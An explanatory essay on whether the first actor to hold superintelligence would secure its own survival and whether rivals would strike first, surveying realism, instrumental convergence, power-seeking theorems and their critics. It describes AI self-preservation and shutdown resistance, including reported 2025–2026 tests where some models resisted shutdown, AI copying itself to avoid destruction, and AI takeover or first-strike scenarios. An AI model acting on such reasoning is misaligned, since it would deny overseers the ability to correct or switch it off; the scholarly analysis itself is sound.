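# Would the First Actor to Possess Superintelligence Secure Its Own Survival First, and Would Rivals Strike Before It Could?

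## What is the argument, and what does each step assume?

Superintelligence is hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that would far outdo humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The stage below it, artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do most cognitive tasks about as well as skilled humans. Philosophers, and more recently strategists, have asked what would happen to the balance of power if one party reached superintelligence first. One answer is that this party would use it to secure its own survival, and that others, expecting this, would feel pressed to attack before superintelligence arrived.

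The first actor is the party that first possesses or controls superintelligence, or the AI itself if nobody controls it. Until that moment it is only the leader. A rival is any party whose security the leader's success would threaten, usually another great power. The argument then needs six premises:

1. Superintelligence gives its first holder a decisive strategic advantage: a lead large enough to dominate all others if the holder chooses to.
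2. The holder would put its own survival first.
3. Making that survival safe would endanger others.
4. Rivals can foresee this.
5. Rivals can still act before the advantage exists.
6. Acting early looks better to rivals than waiting.

Premises 1 to 3 make up the first half of the argument and premises 4 to 6 the second. Either half could hold without the other, because rivals act on their beliefs, which may be wrong. A frightened rival could bomb a leader that had no wish to dominate anyone, and if nobody else took superintelligence seriously, a leader bent on domination could reach it unopposed.

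### Where the idea came from

Most of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In his short note *What is a Singleton?* (2005), published in a journal in 2006, he wrote up remarks he had first published in 2002. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, whose powers include preventing any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy. It could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a friendly superintelligent machine that stayed in the background and only enforced a few rules. Bostrom made much of the first half of the argument when he remarked that an agency with a decisive technological lead could use it to stop others catching up, above all in the fields its security depends on. He also wrote that creating a singleton by force among powerful opponents could be costly and risky, and that trying to prevent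 one could be too.

The term "decisive strategic advantage" comes from Chapter 5 of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to Katja Grace's summary of the chapter, *Superintelligence 7* (2014), Bostrom meant technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination, and he thought whether a project gained them would depend on its lead over the next one. In past technology races, the leader was ahead by a few months to a few years. If AI improved at an accelerating rate, a project that began slightly behind could be far inferior by the time the leader reached superintelligence. Bostrom also expected large powers that saw this coming to monitor such projects or take them over. The closest historical parallel is the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949, which Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* describes as a chance, in theory, for Washington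 to make itself an unchallengeable world government.

A decade later, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, turned the argument into a proposal for national strategy. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he claimed that a lead of a year or two could matter as much as the American-led coalition's technology did against Iraq in 1991, and he urged the United States and its allies to secure such a lead. He also conceded the second half of the argument, writing that the incentives for first strikes would be "tremendous", at least initially. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the case for racing undermines itself, because if superintelligence would give its owner military dominance, other states have strong reason to stop the race by force. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric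 Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, proposes to build deterrence on that reaction. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a regime in which rivals sabotage any bid for AI dominance.

### What has to be true, and what follows if it is not

Both halves rest on premise 1, which Katzke and Futerman adopt for the sake of argument without defending it. They say it requires a very fast or discontinuous jump in military capability, since other states could match a gradual improvement with projects of their own. It also requires superintelligence to defeat nuclear deterrence, which depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. The standard example is a missile submarine on patrol, because an attacker who cannot find it cannot stop it from firing back. *Situational Awareness* describes superintelligence finding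 even the quietest submarines, which is one of the argument's most speculative and important claims.

There is a respectable case that premise 1 is false. Kokotajlo (2019) sets it out, before disputing it, in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. On this view, growth would be continuous, trade and theft would spread the technology, and coalitions would form against the leader. In a reply that Grace published with her summary, the AI researcher Paul Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. The required rise shrinks as budgets grow, though. *Situational Awareness* discusses training clusters costing $100 billion and more, and on Christiano's arithmetic a project of that size would need a hundredfold rise, which is still enormous but no longer absurd.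 If premise 1 fails, the first holder of superintelligence is one strong power among several, and a rival would do better to copy the technology than to start a war over it.

Premise 2 is about motive. For states, Katzke and Futerman take it from defensive realism, the theory that states act mainly to prevent threats to their own survival. For an AI system, it usually rests on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would share some means, such as staying in existence. For example, being alive and having money are useful both to people who want to write novels and to people who want to cure malaria. The premise would be false for a holder that cared more about something else than its own survival and would accept real risk to itself for it, though rivals might still mistakenly fear that holder.

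Under premise 3, even a holder that wants only to be safe is dangerous to its rivals. This is because of the security dilemma, in which steps that make one side safer make the other less safe. A perfect missile shield, the clearest example, protects its owner from attack but also lets the owner attack without fear of retaliation. If the holder could instead protect itself while leaving everyone else's defences intact, premises 1 and 2 could both be true and rivals would still have little to fear.

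The premise may also be weaker than it looks even where the holder has the power to do harm. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney distinguishes a decisive advantage, which would let the United States defeat any adversary, from an overwhelming one, which would let it do so with negligible loss or risk to itself. If the United States had only a decisive advantage, disempowering China might not be worth the trouble, because it would divert resources from economic growth, forgo trade, and perhaps put American cities at risk from surviving warheads.

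Premise 4, foresight, is easy to take for granted when reading people who think about superintelligence for a living. Delaney expects China to follow American AI projects closely, but notes that a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States doubt that today's large language models will scale up to superintelligence. Even if spies find out what a laboratory is building, they can't find out how it will change the balance of power, because nobody knows. If premise 4 fails, rivals don't attack early, and the events described in the first half of the argument proceed uninterrupted.

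Premises 1 and 5 are hard to satisfy together. Premise 1 is most plausible if AI improves too fast for followers to keep up, since slower progress may never produce a decisive advantage. But premise 5 requires progress slow enough for rivals to notice and respond. Delaney describes a middle range, a takeoff lasting months to years, in which both might hold. The argument therefore works only for some range of speeds, and how wide that range is remains a guess. Secrecy would also defeat premise 5, though Katzke and Futerman think a project of the necessary size probably could not be hidden.

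Premise 6 is that attacking early looks better to a rival than its other options. It can look better than waiting because of a commitment problem, in which a party that will be stronger later cannot bind itself now not to exploit that strength. For example, a shop about to drive its last competitor out of town can promise to keep its prices low, but once the competitor is gone, nobody is left to punish it for raising them. However, attacking a nuclear-armed leader could bring on the disaster the attack was meant to avoid, and the rival has alternatives such as racing, stealing the technology and bargaining. If one of these looks better, premise 6 fails, and the rival will not attack even if it sees the danger and has the means to strike.

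Delaney, unusually, estimates probabilities for a version of this argument, with the United States as leader and China as rival. He gives about 70% to China expecting near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence. Given that, he puts about 60% on China taking action that delays American AI development by at least six months, and, given both, another 60% on the United States backing down. Multiplying all three gives about 25%. But the last step concerns whether coercion works, not whether rivals strike. The first two alone give 42%, and the actions he counts include cyberattacks and covert sabotage as well as missiles. These are one analyst's judgements, and they are mainly useful for showing how few steps it takes, even when each is likely, for the combined probability to fall to about even.

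### Preventive and preemptive attack

An attacker acts preventively to stop a rival from becoming much stronger later, and preemptively when it believes the rival is about to attack. Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, when Iraq had no bomb, was preventive. The usual example of preemption is Israel's strike on Egyptian airfields in June 1967, when Egyptian troops were massed in Sinai, though historians still argue about how imminent an Egyptian attack was.

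Writers on AI often use "preemption" and "prevention" interchangeably. Katzke and Futerman call strikes on an unfinished project "preemptive" because they would come before the superintelligence exists, and *Information Hazards in AI Races* describes rivals attacking "to preempt" a technology that could shift relative power. By the strict definitions, both mean prevention. The distinction matters because preemption has much better standing in law and in ordinary moral opinion, and because the two rest on different evidence. Preemption responds to visible signs of an attack, such as massed troops, but a rival looking at a foreign data centre sees no attack under way and has only a forecast to go on. The distinction could disappear just before the project is finished, if a rival believed that the leader would move against its nuclear forces within days of finishing.

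### Who the first actor might be

The strategic literature is mostly about states. Katzke and Futerman think only well-resourced states could afford a first superintelligence project, and Delaney treats the United States and China as single decision-makers. He admits that this fits China better than the United States, where private companies make many of the key decisions about AI.

If the first actor were a company, it would be on some government's territory. In the discussion under Grace's summary, Christiano thought it significantly more likely that others would confiscate an economically dominant firm's assets by force than that the firm would start seizing the world's resources without serious repercussions. The company's nearest rival may therefore be its own government, which could use police against it, while a foreign power would have to use missiles.

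The group that builds a system might not be the group that controls it. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, pimpale asks whether a rogue employee who controlled the system for a few hours, or a military coup that held it for a few days, could gain a decisive advantage. For a small group or a single ruler, survival includes staying in power at home. *Situational Awareness* describes a dictator whose perfectly obedient robotic army and police rule out coups and popular revolts.

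If the AI system itself is the first actor, its rival is all of humanity, including the people who built it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes a security dilemma in which humans fear that the AI will gain the upper hand, the AI anticipates that they may shut it down, and both may have an incentive to strike first even if both would prefer to cooperate. There might also be no first actor. As Grace points out, an AI could outperform all of humanity combined without dominating anyone if many parties each controlled copies of it.

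### How near superintelligence looked in late 2026

Forecasters disagree by decades. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts whose combined estimate gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. They report that estimates have quickly become earlier since then, with many people now expecting AGI within a decade and a few maintaining that it has already arrived. In 2024, Aschenbrenner was writing of AGI around 2027. Most of these dates are for AGI, but the argument depends on how long it would then take to reach superintelligence. More than half of the surveyed experts saw at least a 50% chance that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI overtaking humans at most tasks. Sceptics answer that even brilliant ideas have to get through procurement and production before they change anything. AI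 coding agents now play a large part in building AI, which Rendall and colleagues think may be the early stages of a self-reinforcing cycle. They also judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

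## Would the first actor put its own survival first?

Premise 2 is that whoever gained superintelligence would put its own survival ahead of its other aims. How plausible this is depends on who the first actor is, because survival means different things for a state, a company, a dictator and a piece of software. A company can close without anybody dying, and an AI system can stop running on one computer while an identical copy keeps running on another. The most developed theories of survival as a motive are about states.

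### States

Realism is the school of international relations that explains state behaviour mainly by power and insecurity. Kenneth Waltz gave its best-known modern statement in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He started from anarchy, which to realists means only that no authority stands above states to protect them. A government may want to get rich, spread a religion or stay out of other people's wars, but it can do none of these once a neighbour has conquered it. Because nearly every other aim depends on survival, Waltz concluded that security is the highest end under anarchy.

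Waltz assumed that states seek survival in order to build a theory, but he allowed that some might value other things more, including merging with another state. He still expected the assumption to predict well, partly because states that neglect their security tend to lose wars and influence, which leaves the careful ones in charge. Rendall and colleagues argue similarly that actors in an AI race who do not put power first are likely to lose influence to those who do. This kind of selection could explain why the winner of the race would care a great deal about security, but it could not keep the winner that way, because it works through competition and a party with a decisive strategic advantage has no serious competitors left.

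John Mearsheimer drew a harsher conclusion in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001). He assumed that great powers have no authority above them, can all hurt each other, are uncertain of each other's intentions, put survival first, and have rational leaders. He argued that they therefore keep looking for chances to gain power at each other's expense, since no government can know how much power it will need against the rivals it may face in twenty years. The safest position is to dominate everyone. He thought no state could dominate the whole world in practice, mainly because oceans make conquest difficult, unless it gained clear nuclear superiority. A decisive strategic advantage would be the same kind of exception, so on his theory the first actor would take the opportunity to dominate.

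Defensive realists, whose view Katzke and Futerman adopt, think that a state wants enough security and can stop once it has enough. If it seeks more, this usually backfires, because frightened neighbours form alliances against it. The usual example of restraint is Bismarck, who declared Germany "saturated" after unifying it in 1871 and spent nearly two decades trying to keep the peace in Europe. His successors dropped the policy, which is roughly what Mearsheimer would have told Germany's neighbours to expect.

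Defensive realists give two reasons for a state to show restraint, and superintelligence affects them differently. The first, that other states would ally against it, disappears because no alliance could defeat a state with a decisive advantage. The second, that a safe state doesn't need more power, becomes stronger, but only while the advantage lasts. A government confident of keeping its lead could safely do nothing, but if it expected its rivals to build their own superintelligence within a year, even a defensive realist might advise it to use its advantage before they do.

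Both theories are also limited because they derive the survival motive from anarchy. Rendall and colleagues point out that a state with a decisive advantage could replace anarchy with hierarchy, with itself at the top. Realism may then be a fair guide to whether a state would seek that position but a poor guide to how it would behave once there.

#### States that gave up peacefully

Some states have let themselves disappear. In August 1990 East Germany's freely elected parliament voted 294 to 62 to join the Federal Republic, and on 3 October the country ceased to exist. The Soviet Union is the more important case because it was a superpower. When the leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus declared it dissolved in December 1991, it had more than 20,000 nuclear warheads and no foreign army was attacking it. Hardliners had tried to hold it together with a coup that August but gave up within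 three days.

Realists have answers to both cases. East Germany had relied on Soviet troops and had little chance of lasting once Moscow withdrew its support. Most of its citizens also saw themselves as part of a German nation that would continue and be richer. As for the Soviet Union, Russia kept its seat on the United Nations Security Council and eventually all of its nuclear weapons, so perhaps the state shrank and changed its name. Each answer is reasonable, but together they make it hard to say what counts as a state's survival, and a theory that can count both outcomes as survival predicts very little. Boris Yeltsin's career interests also conflicted with the union's survival, because its end made him the ruler of an independent country instead of the leader of one of fifteen republics under somebody else.

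People may also prefer risking destruction to living on someone else's terms. Rendall and colleagues quote a passage from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang on the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which meant that losing to communism was worse than risking nuclear war. They also note that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis. A government that put the physical survival of its population strictly first would have backed down sooner. Governments seem to protect their independence and their way of life most stubbornly, and they will risk lives for both.

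### Why people might not press their advantage

A government that wants to survive can still decline to use a decisive advantage to secure its survival. In Chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gave several reasons why a human group able to take over the world might pass up the chance, as the United States did during its nuclear monopoly.

Few people would bet everything they own on a coin toss to double it, and few governments would bet their whole territory on a one-in-ten chance of having ten times as much. Both bets break even on average in money or land, but they are bad bets because of diminishing returns. A second house, for example, is worth less to its owner than the first. People may also dislike risk for its own sake.

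Many people do not maximise anything. They look for an outcome that is good enough, refuse to do certain things whatever the benefits, or act as they think a president or a general ought to act. Nobody knows how a seizure of power will turn out, either, and revolutionaries who win often end up with something quite different from what they promised.

The most interesting of Bostrom's reasons is internal disagreement. If a hundred people run a project, sixty of them could take over and shut out the rest. Thirty-five of the sixty could then do the same to the other twenty-five, and twenty of the thirty-five to the remaining fifteen. Anyone who foresees this has a reason to keep the existing rules, which give everyone at least a little protection. Finally, even a one-sided nuclear war would have been ruinous for the side that started it, in lives, money and conscience.

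These reasons make conquest less likely, but they don't count against putting survival first, because an actor that has enough and dislikes gambling is the kind that puts safety first. Whether it would use its advantage against rivals depends on which course looks riskier. If rivals are a long way behind, caution means leaving things as they are. If they are three months behind and frightened, a cautious government could persuade itself that domination is the safe choice. Superintelligence might also weaken some of the other restraints. It could make victory easier and its results more predictable, and a group whose machines did the work of soldiers and officials would have fewer insiders to worry about, which is why some writers fear AI-enabled coups.

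Bostrom thought that an AI might lack these restraints. If its goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, the billionth is worth as much to it as the first, so it would always stake everything it had on an even chance of slightly more than doubling it. It might also have no aversion to risk itself, no rules it refuses to break, no role to live up to and, if all its copies share one goal, no internal factions. He claimed only that an AI *need* not resemble people in these ways. A designer could try to build one that was content with a limited amount of whatever it wanted, and it would have less reason to bet on controlling the world.

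### Companies and rulers

A company survives by staying solvent and independent, but its owners often care about neither if they are offered enough money. In the Revlon case of 1986, the Delaware Supreme Court held that once the sale of a company is inevitable, its directors must get the best price for the shareholders and may no longer try to preserve the firm. AI companies have also occasionally promised to put other goals ahead of their own survival. OpenAI's 2018 charter commits it to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to AGI before it does. Nobody knows whether a company would keep such a promise with its own future at stake.

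A company could protect itself from rival firms by ordinary commercial means. To protect itself from its own government, it would have to become more powerful than the government, and most of its staff would probably not go along with that. It could more easily make itself indispensable by selling the government what it wants in return for protection. The government's motives would then matter more than the company's. This could change if the executives began to see themselves as rulers rather than as people running a business.

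For a dictator, survival can mean literally staying alive. Unlike a prime minister who loses an election, he may be killed if he loses power. Nicolae Ceaușescu fled a crowd in Bucharest on 22 December 1989, and a firing squad shot him three days later. A ruler in his position would have good reason to use the first hours of a decisive advantage to make sure that nobody could remove him.

A ruler's survival is different from his country's, though, and he may be willing to sacrifice one for the other. In March 1945, with the war lost, Hitler ordered the destruction of Germany's remaining factories, bridges and railways, which the population would need to live after his defeat. So premise 2 is most plausible for an insecure ruler, but his own generals and citizens may have the most to fear. A foreign rival would be in danger mainly if the ruler believed it was plotting against him, or if he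 needed a foreign enemy to stay in office. Some rulers also give up power, as Mikhail Gorbachev did in December 1991, when he resigned without trying to keep his post by force.

### An AI system

A dictator fears death for biological reasons that an AI does not share. The argument that an AI would protect itself anyway goes back to Steve Omohundro's paper *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) summarises it as four drives that any efficient goal-directed system would show, whatever its goal. The system would try to become more efficient, protect its goal from changes, gain resources, and avoid destruction or shutdown. Nobody has to program these drives in. A machine that keeps a greenhouse warm cannot do so after someone unplugs it, so if it can work this out, it has a reason to prevent that, even if it has no feelings about being on or off.

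In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom developed this into the instrumental convergence thesis and added developing better technology to the list. He paired it with the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. We might therefore be able to predict some of what a superintelligence would do without knowing its final goal.

Bostrom qualified the point about survival in two ways that later discussions often leave out. His argument covers agents whose goals concern the future, since only they have something left to do. He also thought that preserving its goals was in a sense more basic for an AI than surviving. Software can copy itself or move to another machine, so an AI could lose its body or computer without losing anything it cares about, as long as something with the same goal carried on. On this account, an AI would put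 its goal first and treat survival as one of several means to it. It might even delete itself to make way for a more capable successor with the same goal.

#### A small decision tree

The best-known attempt to prove something here comes from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They describe the world as a Markov decision process, a model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and collects a numerical reward in each state. They then leave the rewards open and ask which actions would be best under most of the possible rewards. A simplified version looks like this:

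- The agent can accept shutdown, in which case it stays off for good.
- Or it can stay on, in which case it chooses one of three lasting outcomes, A, B or C.

Suppose that the agent is patient, so that only the lasting outcome matters, and that the four outcomes (off, A, B and C) are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points in some order. There are 24 possible orders. "Off" gets the 4 points in six of them, and in the other 18 the agent does better by staying on. With 999 alternatives to "off", shutdown would be best for only one agent in a thousand. The calculation doesn't assume that the agent wants to live. Shutdown is usually not the best choice because it rules out every other outcome, and the agent's favourite is probably one of those.

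Turner and colleagues' theorem generalises this count. Take any reward function and consider all the ways of shuffling its rewards among the states. If the lasting outcomes that lie down one path include a copy of those that lie down another, then, under some conditions about overlap, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour the path with more outcomes. They also define the agent's power in a state *s*:

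POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the agent cares about the future, V* is the total discounted reward it gets by acting as well as possible from *s* onwards, R(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* now, and E is the average over the reward functions it might have. Power is roughly how well an agent with unknown goals could expect to do from a given state. If rewards are drawn at random between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has power 1/2, since only one outcome is available. A state with a choice of two lasting outcomes has power 2/3, because the better of two random draws averages 2/3. For the agent that stays on in the tree above, power is 3/4.

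One of their examples is Pac-Man, with the same maze and ghosts but any other reward function in place of the game's scoring. If walking into the ghost on the left ends the game, avoiding it is still better under most reward functions, because the other directions lead to thousands of lasting outcomes.

The theorem covers agents that act perfectly in a finite model, unlike real AI systems. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends it to a wide range of imperfect ways of making decisions, including any that depend only on the expected utility of the outcomes. Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but say they do not formally understand when power-seeking would disempower anyone else. They also note that designers do not choose rewards at random.

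#### The critics

The philosopher David Thorstad presses that last point in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He objects that an agent acts on the values it has, not on shuffled versions of them. If the agent in the tree gives 4 points to "off", it will shut down, even though 18 of the 24 orders would have led it to stay on. The count is informative only if training an AI is something like drawing one of the orders at random, so that an agent content with shutdown would arise only by luck. The theorem does not show that training works this way.

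Thorstad also challenges the counting itself with a thought experiment that replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a huge network of states that the agent can never leave and in which it does only harmless things, such as counting sheep. Dreamland contains more lasting outcomes than the rest of the world, so by the theorem most reward functions would favour going there. If that is right, we could neutralise dangerous AIs by telling them about Dreamland. An intelligent agent is much more likely to see all the sheep-counting states as practically the same and ignore their number. But then we cannot infer much about how an agent would regard shutdown from the fact that it is only one state. This seems a serious problem for the proof, but less so for the informal point about the greenhouse, which never depended on counting states.

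Another criticism is that something can be useful without being worth pursuing. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow writes that being a billionaire would help him with many of his aims, but he doesn't intend to try to become one because it would take too much time and he would probably fail. An AI might likewise find survival useful but do little to secure it. For example, a robot delivering milk would only delay the delivery if it stopped on the way to secure its power supply.

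Gallow then asks what a rational superintelligence would do if its desires were drawn at random from all possible desires. He shows that, in a one-off choice between any two acts, it is exactly as likely to prefer one as the other. This includes a choice between living and dying, since random desires are as likely to favour a world in which the AI has died as one in which it survives. In a series of choices, he finds biases towards keeping options open, leaving less to chance and, in many decisions, preserving its present desires, but no general bias towards survival.

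Gallow would agree that the agent in the tree probably stays on, but he argues that the choice that leaves more options open is not always the safer one. For example, an AI might have to choose between a safe exit, which ends the game, and a round of Russian roulette, after which it faces the same choice again if it is still alive. With at most ten rounds, it has eleven possible plans, because it can leave before any round or play them all, and ten of the eleven begin with pulling the trigger. If every plan is equally likely, the AI will very probably risk its life straight away. The example is contrived, and a dead agent usually has no options, so in most realistic cases keeping options open will still mean staying alive. Gallow does not claim to know how common the exceptions are, because he has a way to assign probabilities to an AI's desires but not to the decisions it might face.

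One objection is that nobody builds AI systems with random desires. Gallow assumes random desires for the sake of argument, and he notes that an AI trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to want something arbitrary. But taking real training into account does not clearly help the sceptics, because companies want systems that can carry out long, open-ended work, and the longer a task lasts, the more useful it is to survive to finish it. A robot instructed to run a company for thirty years has much more use for survival than one delivering a quart of milk this afternoon.

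Nathaniel Sharadin questions an earlier step. An agent has an instrumental reason to do something only if doing it can promote one of the agent's goals, just as opening an umbrella promotes staying dry only if the umbrella has no holes. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin examines two accounts of promoting a goal, one based on probability and the other on how well things fit the goal. He argues that it is not true on either account that acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal an AI might have. Staying switched on requires much less than that, so one can accept his argument about resources and still think that the greenhouse machine has a reason to stay on. But he adds that his argument can be adapted to other dangerous behaviour, such as seeking extreme power, which would include an AI trying to control everyone who might ever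 threaten it.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep the goals it has. If they are right, an AI might not protect even its goals, though Gallow finds goal preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list.

#### Replies, and current models

Some arguments for shutdown resistance don't assume that an agent's goals are random. Elliott Thornley proved one in 2024, and Thorstad (2026) sets it out and criticises it in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Thornley imagines an agent that can press its own shutdown button, leave it alone, or stop others from pressing it. Given six assumptions about its preferences, the agent will reliably block the button if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and reliably press it if it prefers what it expects to happen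 with the button pressed. So an agent would leave the button to its owners only if it had no preference between those outcomes. Most agents with work left to do would have a preference, and many would prefer to stay on.

One of the six assumptions is that the agent does not intrinsically care whether it has tampered with the button. Thorstad thinks it might. He gives the example of his dog, which would normally rather eat something disgusting it has picked up on a walk, but drops it when asked because being asked changes its preference. An AI could likewise prefer to keep working in general but prefer to stop when asked. The example shows that such a preference is coherent, but whether developers can train it into a superintelligence, and keep it there, is an open technical question.

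In tests in 2025 and 2026, some leading models resisted shutdown in some situations, although clearer instructions reduced or removed the resistance in most cases. Thorstad considers these results weak evidence about how future systems would act when a catastrophe is at stake, but they are also only weak evidence that those systems would be safe. Experts are divided. Rendall and colleagues report that 40% of AI researchers in the 2023 survey saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI, superintelligent or not, by 2043.

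### Valuing survival, putting it first, and wanting it guaranteed

Much of this disagreement comes from confusing three motives of different strength. An actor *values survival* if it would give up something to stay in existence. It *puts survival first* if it would give up any of its other aims when they conflict with staying in existence. It *wants survival guaranteed* if it finds even a small risk unacceptable and would keep making sacrifices to reduce that risk from 1% to 0.1% and then towards zero.

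The arguments support the claim that most possible first actors would value survival. Waltz's reasoning supports it for states, and Omohundro's supports it for AI systems with unfinished work. Gallow's results show that rationality alone does not lead an agent to value survival, but they apply to agents with randomly chosen goals, and an AI with a long-term project is not such an agent.

The case for expecting the first actor to put survival first is much weaker. Insecure rulers and states that expect to lose their lead come closest to doing so. Most governments accept some danger for the sake of independence or principle, and companies let themselves be bought. For an AI, the usual argument for self-preservation counts against putting survival first, because if survival is only a means to a goal, the AI should give it up whenever that serves the goal better. Thorstad adds that agents usually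 have several goals. Money would help him with many of his, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Similarly, an AI with some concern for human wishes could value its survival and still let people switch it off.

To conclude that an actor would want its survival guaranteed, we must also assume that it fears others or plans far ahead. In Mearsheimer's theory, states want that guarantee because they can never be sure what others will do. Without that fear, the desire for a guarantee depends on how far ahead the actor plans. An actor that faces a 1% risk of destruction every year has about a 90% chance of lasting ten years, which is good enough for most politicians. The same risk leaves only about a 37% chance of lasting a century and practically none of lasting ten thousand years. An AI with a goal that stretched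 over ten thousand years would have to cut the annual risk to 0.01% to have even that 37% chance, so it would care about dangers that a human government would ignore. An actor with a limited goal or a short horizon would gain little from the extra safety.

Premise 2 is therefore probably too strong in claiming that most first actors would put survival first. The argument may not need such a strong premise. Priorities only matter when aims conflict, and if superintelligence let an actor protect itself with few downsides, an actor that merely valued survival might do a great deal to protect itself. Gallow warns against assuming that the downsides would be few, since a downside is whatever the agent would rather avoid, and we do not know what an AI would rather avoid. We know a little more about human holders. Many of them would count harm to other people as a downside, though some rulers would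 not.

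## What would it take to guarantee survival, and what would that do to everyone else?

Premise 3 is that the first actor could not make itself safe without endangering others. Whether this is true depends on how much safety it wants. It could only protect itself, by securing its computer networks, building missile defences and spreading out its factories and data centres. It could also prevent anyone else from building superintelligence, so that nothing as capable as its own system could attack it. Or it could take control of the whole world and become a singleton. Each option would make the first actor safer than the one before, but would leave its rivals less safe.

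### Protecting itself

Much of this is easy for an AI system because it can copy itself. The reasoning comes from *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a paper from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman wrote it in 2022. Suppose a computer keeps three copies of a file, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of going wrong, and always follows the majority. It makes a mistake only if at least two copies fail together, and the chance of that is about three in a million. Adding copies reduces the risk exponentially, and keeping them in different cities prevents a single fire or earthquake from destroying them all.

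Keeping several copies only works if they fail independently. A fire in one city does not make a fire in another more likely, but an enemy who finds one copy and works out how the AI hid it will use that knowledge to look for the rest.

A state can disperse its industry and have a superintelligence search its software for flaws, but it can't copy its population. To protect its cities from nuclear attack, it has to be able to shoot down missiles, and that ability is what frightens other countries.

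In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that how much a state's defences frighten its neighbours depends on whether attack is easier than defence and whether the neighbours can tell which of the two the state is preparing for. When defence is easier and looks different from offence, cautious states can all be safe at once. Russia, for example, built its railways to a wider gauge than its neighbours', which made it harder for an army to cross the border by train in either direction. When attack is easier and looks the same as defence, even peaceful states have to arm, and they may have to strike first. The other two combinations are less dangerous than this one. If attack is easier but recognisable, peaceful states can at least show that they are peaceful. If defence is easier but hard to recognise, a state that misjudges its neighbour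 has time to correct the mistake.

Other governments would find it hard to tell whether preparations made with superintelligence were for defence or attack. Most of the world's computers run on a few operating systems, so a list of flaws to repair at home would also show how to break into computers abroad, and a foreign government could not see which use was intended. Scientific research raises the same problem, as Patell and Guest point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026). Even if an AI refused to help attack another country, it could still contribute to new technologies that its owner could turn into weapons without its help.

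Nobody knows whether attack or defence would be easier. A superintelligence might find and fix every vulnerability in a network, or there might always be one more. Rivals would lose very little if the first actor only repaired its software and moved its factories, but much more if it built a working missile shield.

### Why a second superintelligence changes the problem

The first actor can test its defences only against its own system or less capable opponents. Another superintelligence could find flaws the first actor missed, design missiles that get through its shield, and locate its hidden copies. So even an actor that wishes no one harm has to consider what it would do if a second superintelligence appeared.

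The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein study a version of this in a draft on what they call the polarity problem, which is whether one superintelligence or several will end up shaping the future. In their simplest model there are two power-seeking AIs, and the second starts developing some time after the first. That delay is the lag. An attack is anything that permanently disempowers an opponent that has not yet prepared a defence. The first AI ends up alone if

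attack time < lag + defence time

Suppose an attack takes 30 days to prepare and a defence takes 20. If the second AI is 15 days behind, its defence is ready on day 35, five days too late. If it is only five days behind, its defence is ready on day 25 and both survive. The time each AI needs to become dangerous doesn't affect the outcome, as long as it is the same for both.

The leader has the advantage in this model, because the follower loses even if defence is exactly as quick as attack. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give an example in which someone is confident that the lag will be months and that attacks and defences will take days. The probabilities in the example imply at least a 92% chance of a single winner. But Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that the leader attacks as soon as it can, that the two cannot reach a bargain, and that an attack on an undefended opponent always works.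 So we can't use the model to judge whether a first actor that only wanted to be safe would attack.

The example with the 15-day lag does show why such an actor might feel hurried. The leader has to begin its attack by day 5 to finish before the other side's defence is ready. If it spends the first week thinking it over, it loses the option for good and has to live with an equal whose intentions it can't be sure of.

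The pressure is weaker if superintelligences are good at defending themselves against each other. The first actor would have a head start in building defences as well as weapons, and if those defences were reliable, it could let others catch up. Premise 3 therefore depends heavily on the balance between attack and defence among machines that don't exist yet, and we have no evidence about that balance.

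### Stopping everyone else

If the first actor did want to prevent a second superintelligence, it would have to find and stop every project that could build one. It could sabotage their computers. It could also control the supply of advanced chips, since training the best models takes a great many of them and only a few companies can make them. Or it could offer other countries a treaty that gave them a share of the benefits if they gave up their own projects, and threaten those that refused.

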